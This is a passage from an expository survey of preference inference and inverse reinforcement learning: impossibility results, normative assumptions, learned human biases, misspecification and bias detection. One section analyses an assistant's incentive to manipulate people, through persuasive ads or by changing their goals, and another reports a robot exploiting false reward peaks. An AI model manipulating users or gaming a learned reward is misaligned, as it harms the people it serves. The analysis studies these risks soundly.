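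Economists and machine learning researchers both infer people's preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The usual model, which machine learning researchers call *noisy rationality*, adds some randomness, so that people mostly choose good actions and occasionally choose worse ones. Because this model treats mistakes as random, anyone using it will infer that the gym-goer, who makes the same mistake every evening, simply wants the doughnut.

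Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) found in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person errs can infer nothing about the person's reward from behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They later retitled the paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

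### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In their model, a reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A *planner* is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it represents all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A *decomposition* of a policy π is a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. The reward function corresponds to the true reward and the planner to the corruption function. The observer sees only the policy.

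Suppose there is one situation with two actions, taking tea or taking coffee, and the person always takes tea. At least three decompositions fit.

| Decomposition | What the planner does | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

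An assistant that acts on the greedy decomposition will bring tea, one that acts on the anti-greedy decomposition will bring coffee, and one that acts on the indifferent decomposition has no reason to bring either. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decompositions *degenerate*, because they fit the behaviour without describing anything we would recognise as a person's wishes and failings.

The observer also can't rule out any reward function, because the indifferent planner ignores its input and produces the observed policy from every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever the assistant does, its worst-case regret is at least half the maximum, as in the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards.

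### Why more observation does not help

Even when the observer knows the planner, several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. Another part, called *shaping*, matters more. Give each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add

Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

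to the reward for each action, where β is the discount factor, by which a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. Summed over the person's whole future, these additions cancel except for the Φ of the starting situation, which the person can't influence, so their behaviour stays the same. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, this ambiguity remains however rich the data from one environment are.

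Observing the person in another environment can reduce this ambiguity. If the same actions lead to different places there, the additions no longer cancel, so rewards that used to predict the same behaviour may now predict different behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Cao and colleagues. They also show that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless if the assistant uses the reward only in the environment where it learned it.

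When the planner is unknown, observing the person in more environments doesn't narrow down the reward. If the person drinks tea at home, coffee at work and beer on holiday, an indifferent planner can reproduce all three choices with a reward of zero, and a greedy planner can reproduce them with a reward of 1 for whatever the person drinks in each place. These degenerate decompositions can be extended to fit every new observation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume from the start that the observer knows the entire policy and can predict the person perfectly.

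The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar assumption in an earlier essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even for a simulated person making simple decisions in a toy world.

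Christiano argues that a more accurate model of a human expert's behaviour always helps an assistant that only has to match the expert, but even a perfect model yields only a copy. To do better than the expert, the assistant must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. It can't learn this by improving its predictions, because mistakes are as predictable as sensible choices. Christiano doubts that writing down a model of human error would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He adds that if there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue for them.

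### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Impossibility results of this kind often no longer apply once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but the line is the simplest and usually predicts the eleventh point best. Similarly, one might hope that the simplest decomposition of a person's behaviour into reward and irrationality is the one a psychologist would recognise.

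Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. Let H be the shortest program that outputs what the person does in any situation (the person's policy). Applying the planner to the reward function produces this policy, so no decomposition of the policy into a planner and a reward function can be much shorter than H.

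The degenerate decompositions come very close to this minimum:

- The indifferent planner runs H, and its reward function always returns 0.
- The greedy planner needs one line to pick the action with the highest reward. Its reward function runs H and returns 1 if the action matches H's output, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-greedy decomposition is the same, with "lowest" for "highest" and −1 for 1.

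If H were a billion bits long and the extra lines added a thousand bits, these decompositions would be 0.0001% longer than H.

A reasonable decomposition might combine a reward for health, company and a warm drink with a planner that errs in familiar human ways. A second decomposition reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that flips the signs back before planning exactly as the person does. It produces the same behaviour, and its program is only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to believe that the person pursues health with some lapses rather than illness with extreme incompetence. An assistant that maximised the reversed reward would do the person as much harm as it could.

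The immediate reward of the person's action minus the highest immediate reward available differs between the reasonable decomposition and the degenerate ones. It is 0 in every situation under the greedy and indifferent decompositions, and −1 in every situation under the anti-greedy one. Under the reasonable decomposition it varies, and may be 0 when the person eats an apple but is negative when they go to the dentist for the sake of their teeth or pay too much for a carpet.

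A short program can compute this list of differences from any decomposition. A program for the reasonable decomposition therefore contains enough information to produce both the behaviour and the list. If the list requires much information beyond the behaviour, the reasonable decomposition must be longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong later restated this argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.

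### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate decompositions are close to the shortest possible and that reversing a decomposition barely lengthens it. Both results assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the highest reward, take little code. Their claim that the reasonable decomposition is longer also requires the list of differences to be complex even to someone who already knows the behaviour. They argue for this premise informally but do not prove it, and the published version presents the claim as a conjecture. They acknowledge that a simple way of computing the list from the behaviour would undermine the claim.

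If the brain really contains something like a reward and a biased planner that pursues it, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might consist of exactly those two parts, which make up the reasonable decomposition. The degenerate decompositions would be slightly longer, because each of them contains H. The reasonable decomposition would still be complicated, but H would be just as complicated. However, the reasonable decomposition would be shorter than the degenerate ones by only a few lines of code, and shorter than its own reversed version by even less, so a different programming language could change which one is shortest.

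An engineer could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the reasonable decomposition, which would make that decomposition the simplest. But the engineer would have to know the decomposition already. People may find it natural to explain each other's behavior by wishes and mistakes because their minds have something like this language built in.

An assistant has to separate a person's reward from their mistakes, since it is supposed to serve the reward and avoid repeating the mistakes. This is why the argument doesn't also defeat physics, where many combinations of laws and starting conditions fit the same history. For prediction, any combination that gives the right answers will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong makes this distinction between ascribing preferences to people in order to satisfy them and ascribing goals to them in order to predict what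 they will do.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that counts running time might penalise the greedy planner, which runs H once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a planner with access to the reward function's code could detect that it contains H and run H just once. The indifferent decomposition runs H only once anyway. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent one in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

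### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which favour one decomposition over another even though both produce the same policy. No observation of the person can support or refute these assumptions.

The paper's example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. An observer without normative assumptions treats these reactions as just more behaviour, which a greedy planner with a reward for swearing and blushing explains perfectly. The observer could instead assume that signs of shame or regret show that the person failed to get what they wanted.

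In *Normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong tests how much an observer can infer from this assumption. A person randomly receives a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Because the gift is random, the observer can't tell from the person's behaviour which one they prefer. If their expressed regret is truthful, they prefer the sword. But the observer still can't rule out an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails at lying.

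Once a normative assumption is in place, a preference for simplicity can help interpret further behaviour. If the person also tries to get the sword, an anti-rational explanation needs a planner that is rational about obtaining gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. This planner is more complex than a consistently rational one, so a preference for simplicity counts against it, and does so more strongly as the experiment is repeated with variations.

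The assumption is still too crude. Someone who thanks an elderly relative for an ugly jumper may not be happy with it, and an assistant that treated every expression of regret as genuine might learn to prevent people from expressing it. Armstrong concludes that the assumption needs a detailed account of when regret is genuine, which brings back much of the complexity the assumption was meant to avoid.

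Another essay, *Normative assumptions*, discusses anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Almost everyone calls this a bias. People might also offer more after the seller compliments them, either privately or in a transaction broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers the higher offer perfectly rational in the broadcast case, and somewhere between biased and rational in the private one. The change in behaviour may be the same in all three cases, so we distinguish them by judging which circumstances ought to matter to a person.

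### Restricting the planner

The most common reply is to allow only certain planners. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred simulated agents' restaurant preferences using six planners. Some modelled noisily rational agents, while others modelled agents that were diverted from their plans by a nearby doughnut shop, with or without foreseeing it. The inference worked fairly well, but none of the six planners was anti-rational. Even with this short list, some results took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee temptation".

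In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume a planner that searches for a limited time, acts, and then plans again. This lets their system infer goals even from plans that fail, because limited search explains the failure. The approach is sound to the extent that the assumed planner resembles the real one.

Skalse and Abate found that the standard models of behaviour tolerate some errors, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong belief about where actions lead, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or a larger reward fifty steps later. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the later reward is worth about 1.65, while one who assumes 0.95 will infer about 13. So an observer with a realistic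 list of planners can still be badly wrong about what the person values.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Another reply is that people usually get roughly what they want, so the observer should favour planners that are close to rational. This rules out the anti-greedy and reversed decompositions, and it works well in some domains. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million trips. It used a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano also uses driving from one place to another as his example of a task narrow enough for a simple model of error, but he thought the approach would probably fail for designing a city or running a company.

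However, an observer who always favours the more rational planner will conclude that the person wanted every lapse, including the nightly doughnut, because any behaviour is perfectly rational under a reward for doing exactly that. To limit this preference for rationality, the observer must decide which actions are lapses, which requires another normative assumption.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the starting assumption that people approximately maximise a single utility function. If people construct some preferences only when they have to choose, or hold values they cannot trade off against each other, there may be no single true reward to infer, even with a better planner model.

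### Asking people or looking inside

People often describe their own mistakes, so the observer could ask the gym-goer about the doughnuts. But answers are also behaviour, and a degenerate decomposition can fit them as easily as it fits any other behaviour, so the observer must assume that at least some answers are true. People also sometimes lie or deceive themselves. Other people could label the unreliable answers, but then the observer has to trust the labellers. Armstrong thinks a definition of human values built from such answers would be of some use but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

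He has since suggested that a system that already understands human concepts might need only one broad assumption, for example that a given collection of psychology research is roughly true. This seems the most practical of the proposals, since people largely agree on which behaviours are biases. But the system would then be using the research as its trusted signal, and would inherit any error the psychologists share.

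The observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, the observer might be able to tell from her code whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his confidence. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the code refer to, and the parts of a brain don't come with labels that provide this information.

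Even knowing exactly how an agent works may not be enough to identify its reward. In *Humans have no values*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider sends a signal, then switches to another button, and switches back at the next signal. Although that is the agent's whole program, he finds three plausible rewards for it.

### When the assistant can change the person

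These ambiguities become more serious when an assistant can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the resulting purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are equally consistent with rational people who wanted the products and with people whose planning the advertisements overrode without changing what they wanted.

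Suppose the assistant assigns a 99% probability that the person's original reward still applies after manipulation, and a 1% probability that whatever the person then pursues has become their true reward. If the assistant can make the person pursue a goal that is very easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with the original reward, the 1% chance is enough to give manipulation the higher expected reward. If the person is irrational, the assistant has a reason to interfere even without that 1% chance, because it could gain by making them pursue their original reward perfectly. A correct decomposition would not remove this incentive, since the model assigns no value to people making their own decisions.

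## Learning a demonstrator's bias from tasks whose reward is known

The impossibility result applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. An observer who already knows what a person wants in some tasks can use those tasks as a calibration set, learning how the person errs there and allowing for the same errors in tasks where the goal is unknown. Suppose a driver who has to reach a known address as fast as possible takes the motorway even when it is jammed. When the same driver later sets off for an unknown destination, their choice of the motorway is only weak evidence of where they are going.

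*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated *demonstrators*, the agents whose behaviour the observer learns from. Its motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer that treats mistakes as random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it believes the student overvalues short-term pleasure, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

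### The assumptions

Shah and colleagues first assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. One planner then has to explain the behaviour in all of them, which rules out planners that memorise what the demonstrator did in each. But it doesn't rule out an explanation that reverses both the planner and the sign of every reward. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

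### The two algorithms

Both algorithms need a planner that training can adjust. The standard way to plan a route on a grid is *value iteration*, which gives each square a value and repeatedly updates it from the square's own reward and the value of the best square within reach. Once the values settle, the best move is towards the square within reach that has the highest value. Shah and colleagues use a *value iteration network*, a neural network that performs ten rounds of a similar update, with numbers that training can adjust. It takes a map of the walls and a map of the rewards, and returns a probability for each action in each square. The network is *differentiable*, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in any of its numbers, or in the reward map, would change the output.

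The first algorithm uses the tasks with known rewards:

1. Give the network the walls and true rewards of these tasks, and adjust its parameters until its actions match the demonstrator's.
2. Freeze the parameters. The network now imitates the demonstrator's planning, including the bias.
3. For each task with an unknown reward, start from a guessed reward map and compare the network's actions with the demonstrator's. Adjust the map by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce the mismatch, and leave the network alone.

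The algorithm learns the corruption function, which maps reward to behaviour, then inverts it by searching for a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour.

The second algorithm has no known rewards and relies on near-optimality:

1. Generate random tasks with random rewards, compute the optimal behaviour in each, and train the network to imitate it.
2. Infer a first reward map for each of the demonstrator's tasks, as if the demonstrator were optimal.
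3. From this starting point, adjust the network and the reward maps together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal affects only where gradient descent starts. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it tends to find an explanation close to its starting point, and the reversed explanation is far away.

### The experiment

The tasks were random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Every move could fail and carry the demonstrator sideways. Shah and colleagues gave their demonstrators five biases:

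- The naive discounter overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee this, so it stops at a small reward on the way to a large one.
- The sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and never notices distant rewards.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates the risk of slipping and walks close to penalties.
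- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates that risk and makes wide detours.

Including an unbiased demonstrator, there were six demonstrators. Each also had a noisy version, which chose actions randomly but was more likely to choose those it considered better. The first algorithm received 7,000 tasks with known rewards and had to infer the rewards in another 1,000. The second received 8,000 tasks without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated tasks used to initialise it. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained the network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational agent, then kept that model fixed while inferring rewards.

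Every experiment used ten random seeds. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it follows the inferred reward map, as a percentage of the most it could have collected. The last two columns of the table show the average scores for demonstrators without noise and with noise, respectively.

| Method | All twelve demonstrators | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
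| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Noisy rationality assumed | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Optimality assumed | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |
| Joint learning with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but mostly because they learned how noisy the demonstrator was. An observer who knew only the noise level, and chose the better fixed assumption each time, would have recovered 85.7% of the reward on average. The first algorithm beat this by 3.8 points, and nearly all of that gain came from the noisy versions of the two discounters. It recovered 98.5% and 98.8% of the reward for these two demonstrators, while assuming noisy rationality recovered 77.3% and 74.5%.

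Without noise, learning the bias did no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and an agent that knows this can go there and stay. An inferred reward map can therefore score well even if it is wrong almost everywhere else.

Knowing some rewards didn't always help. For the overconfident demonstrator, the first algorithm, which uses the known rewards, scored 82.1%, while the second scored 86.7%. The second algorithm starts from a network that already plans well, whereas the first has to learn planning from the biased examples.

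### Non-identifiability in practice

When Shah and colleagues fitted the planner and rewards together without the near-optimal initialization, the score fell to 2.6%. Fitting them in alternation gave −3.9%, which is worse than collecting nothing. The impossibility result predicts this failure.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each inferred pair predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. Joint learning from scratch predicted best for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it got 72.4% of actions right, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-optimal start and 62.0% for the first algorithm. The exact planner got only 25.7% right, although it recovered 98.1% of the reward. High accuracy is hard to reach because many squares have several equally good actions. Still, someone choosing a method by its predictions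 would have picked joint learning from scratch, which recovered almost none of the reward.

### The price of a learned planner

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results. To measure how much reward they lost by planning with a network, they replaced it with an exact planner, a version of value iteration that allows gradient descent on the reward. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Even though it assumed the demonstrator was unbiased, it also recovered at least 96% from four of the five noise-free biased demonstrators and 87.5% from the myopic one. Because a slightly wrong but exact model did better than a learned one, they concluded that the losses from approximate planning far outweigh the benefit of learning the bias.

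That conclusion holds only for demonstrators without noise. When the demonstrator was unbiased but noisy, the exact planner recovered 8.7%, while the first algorithm recovered 91.4%. The network that assumed optimality recovered only 8.5%, which suggests that both it and the exact planner treated random steps as deliberate. An exact planner fitted to the noise would have been a fairer comparison, but Shah and colleagues do not report one.

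*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) later removed much of the approximation problem by training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The network is trained on tasks whose reward is known. On the same gridworld benchmark, it scored close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator and at least matched the first algorithm each time. Schwarzer and colleagues think it benefits from skipping the two steps that lose accuracy, which are imitating the planner and then searching through it for a reward.

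The experiments also included simulated robot arms, where a score of 0 meant staying at the starting distance from the goal and 1 meant reaching it. In one task, the demonstrator only gestured towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Demonstrators that always reached for a wrong position, such as the mirror image of the goal, did little harm as long as the true goal could be worked out from the wrong one, but heavy noise did more.

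The method needs a lot of labelled data. These experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score on a pick-and-place task fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Where the labelled states didn't cover everything the robot might try, the inferred reward sometimes contained false peaks, and the robot learned to exploit them.

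### Does a bias carry over?

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, their method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that behaviour in the unknown tasks comes from the same distribution as in the known ones. This restates Shah and colleagues' first assumption, and it is the weakest part of the approach. They themselves call it very strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, for different kinds of task. Their experiment couldn't test it because each simulated demonstrator used the same planning rule for every task.

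Evidence from real people suggests that planning changes even within a task. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their model has one reward and several planners that look different distances ahead, and it mixes the planners differently in each situation. It predicted participants' actions correctly 64.7% of the time on the crossing and 71.8% on the motorway. When the mixture was fixed within each episode, accuracy fell to 61.7% and 67.5%.

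When other vehicles were nearby, the model relied more on short-sighted planners for pedestrians and more on far-sighted ones for drivers. An observer who learned from pedestrians that danger shortens people's foresight would misread drivers. The motorway result is tentative because the estimated shift for individual drivers varied a lot between training runs.

Biases may also depend on experience. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of drivers from North Dakota, who have learned to watch for ice, and drivers from southern California, who may ignore it. They infer such habits of attention from simulated driving with a known reward, which corresponds to the first step of Shah and colleagues' first algorithm. Their results suggest that a bias that matters in another task can be hard to detect in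 the known one. A tendency to overlook parked cars was harder to detect than a tendency to overlook traffic cones, because hitting a parked car is so costly that the simulated drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars despite the bias.

The choice of known tasks also matters. If every task ends after two steps, someone who plans two steps ahead behaves just like someone who plans five steps ahead. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) choose tasks by how much each should reveal about a simulated planner's foresight and memory, and find that no single task is best for every purpose. People also improve with practice, so a bias may fade after it is measured. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume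 that people's behaviour stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning.

### How much a wrong model matters

If a learned bias transfers only roughly, the observer has a slightly wrong model of the person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about how much such an error distorts the inferred reward.

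The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of observations and any model, a demonstrator can differ arbitrarily little from the model in every situation and still cause a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the angles that the observer happened to see. These changes hardly affect the behaviour as a whole, but the observer infers the reward from those angles. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

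Their encouraging result is the bound

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model.

The divergence measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and c measures how sharply an action indicates one reward. The bound requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward increases, further increases never make it more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but the bound's prediction held for the biases they simulated.

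Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The cause is reward shaping, which cancels out only at the person's own discount factor. At any other, it leaves a remainder that can be large enough to outweigh the real reward.

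Both results are correct, but they cover different sets of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the unknown reward is a single number, which rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and consider the worst case. They acknowledge that a narrower set might avoid the problem, provided it still contains the true reward. Hong and colleagues' guarantee can also be too loose to help in practice. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, their formula limits the divergence only to 800.

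Skalse and Abate note that misjudging how noisy a noisily rational person is does no harm, since it only rescales the inferred reward. Other errors can reverse the inference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that an observer who is wrong about which options a person had may think the person chose the best available option when they chose the worst, and so update towards the opposite of the true reward.

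*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) provides the most useful evidence on biases like those in Shah and colleagues' experiment. In its simulations, an observer who treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. But an observer who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This favours learning biases even when they transfer imperfectly.

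Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the observer has the right model. In a simulated merging task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever speed they preferred, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preference. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead pulled out to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This may be why Shah and colleagues' first algorithm recovered more from the noisy discounters than from the optimal demonstrator.

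### Tests with real people

With real people, it is hard to find tasks whose reward is truly known. Chan and colleagues used simulations because collecting pairs of behaviour and reward from people is circular. Researchers must get the rewards from the participants' actions or statements, so any mistake about the participants' biases will enter the supposedly known rewards.

Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by using a game with a fixed goal, in which ten people had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled flights, then inferred the pad's position using models that mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot. The inferred position became more accurate as the model more closely resembled the players. The result is encouraging, but the test was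 easy because the only unknown was one horizontal position and the best model came from flights in the same game.

Kim and colleagues use richer tasks, but they compare their inferred rewards with those of a standard method, not with a known true reward. The rewards from the two methods correlated at 0.75 on the crossing and 0.86 on the motorway. Two runs of their own method correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87 on the same tasks, so a more realistic planner changed the inferred reward only slightly more than retraining did. The more realistic planner predicted actions better, but in Shah and colleagues' experiment the best predictor of actions recovered almost none of the reward.

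Researchers can also tell participants what to want. In a user study for *CRED* (2026), people chose between pairs of robot routes after reading that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. These instructions defined the true reward, so the researchers could score the rewards they inferred from people's choices against it. But a participant who thinks robots should stay off the grass may choose routes that avoid it, and the researchers will then count that preference as an error in the inferred reward.

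## Telling a biased user from an unbiased one by intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study an observer who has no known tasks from which to learn a person's bias, but who can change what the person experiences. They prove that a person's choices alone may never show whether the person is biased, and that deliberately causing a run of failures can expose one kind of bias.

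### A user who learns from distorted experience

For example, someone might pick a recipe from an app every evening. Each recipe turns out well with a fixed probability that the user doesn't know. The app records each pick, but not how dinner turned out or what the user thought of it.

In the model, the user's belief about each option is a *Beta distribution*, which works like a count of remembered successes and failures. Beta(5, 1) corresponds to five successes and one failure, with an expected success rate of 5/6. Each evening, the user draws a success rate for each option from its distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, tries uncertain options often at first and then settles on the one that seems best. The user then adds the perceived outcome to the count. This reasoning is sound, but the perceived outcome is the real one after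 a corruption function has been applied to it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the user's choices become close to optimal with experience. Here, the mistakes can last forever.

### Why a fixed filter is invisible

Under a *fixed filter*, the user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

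uμ + v(1 − μ) = v + (u − v)μ.

The same linear equation related true and observed reward for a faulty verifier, where v was the false-positive rate and u − v was the signal factor J.

Suppose u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, and two recipes have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.8. To the biased user, they appear to succeed at rates of 0.6 and 0.78. Take an unbiased user whose recipes have those as their true rates, and give both users the same starting beliefs. Their first choices have the same probabilities. For any given recipe, both users are equally likely to record a success, so their updated beliefs also have the same probabilities, and so do their second choices. Repeating the argument shows that every sequence of choices is equally likely for both users.

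Any method that uses choices to classify users must therefore classify both users as biased with the same probability q. It is wrong about the unbiased user with probability q and about the biased user with probability 1 − q, so at least one of the error rates is 50% or higher. More observation doesn't help, just as it doesn't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward. A Bayesian observer who starts with even odds on these two explanations still has even odds after a million dinners.

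Biechy and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 800 rounds. Standard classifiers trained on the choices were right 50.0% of the time. The small language model Qwen3-4B, reading up to 400 rounds of choices, scored between 48.8% and 50.7%.

The damage depends on J. In the recipe example, J is 0.6, so the apparent gap between the recipes' success rates shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18. The user takes longer to settle but still ends up with the better recipe, so an assistant that only has to identify the better recipe can rely on the user's eventual choice. If u is smaller than v, the ranking reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the worse recipe appears to succeed at a rate of 0.55 and the better one at 0.40, so the user settles on the worse one. An assistant that relied on this choice would keep recommending the worse recipe.

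The equivalence also requires that the observer not know the true success rates. If the app knew from other sources that the rates were 0.5 and 0.8, it could rule out the unbiased user with rates of 0.6 and 0.78, and could then detect the filter after observing enough choices.

### The confirmation trap

The other bias depends on what the user already believes. A user with *confirmation bias* always perceives successes correctly but may take a failure for a success, and does so more often the more they trust the option. Let m be the success rate the user expects. The probability of noticing a failure is then at most

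C × (1 − m)^p,

where C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. If C is 1 and p is 2, a user who expects a 50% success rate notices at most a quarter of failures, and one who expects 90% notices at most one in a hundred.

This can trap the user in a bad choice. After n perceived successes in a row, the user's doubt, 1 − m, is roughly proportional to 1/n. The chance of noticing the next failure falls at least as fast as 1/n^p, and the chance of trying another option falls at least as fast as 1/n^b, where b is the smallest failure count in the user's starting beliefs about the other options. If p and b are both above 1, these chances have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so there is a positive probability that the user never notices a failure and never tries anything else.

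A trapped user loses the same expected amount every round, so their expected total regret grows linearly with time. An unbiased user's total regret grows only logarithmically, because experiments that lose reward become rarer.

In a simulation with four options, the biased user had 17 times the regret of an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user locked onto an option with a true success rate of 50%, although another option's rate was 80%. The set-up made this likely, since the user began by expecting a 67% success rate from the 50% option and 25% from each of the others.

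Milder forms of the bias can even be useful. In *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated learners who see the outcomes of both the chosen and the unchosen option and choose with some randomness. Learners who gave extra weight to confirming outcomes earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than unbiased learners who averaged past rewards. The bias exaggerates the difference between good and bad options, so random noise is less likely to make the learner choose the worse one. Without noise, the advantage disappeared. Finding that a user has a confirmation bias therefore doesn't show that it harms them.

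### Forcing a run of failures

To test for confirmation bias, the observer picks an option that the user already trusts, makes the user take it many times in a row, and turns every outcome into a failure. If the user then freely chooses the same option again, the observer classifies them as biased.

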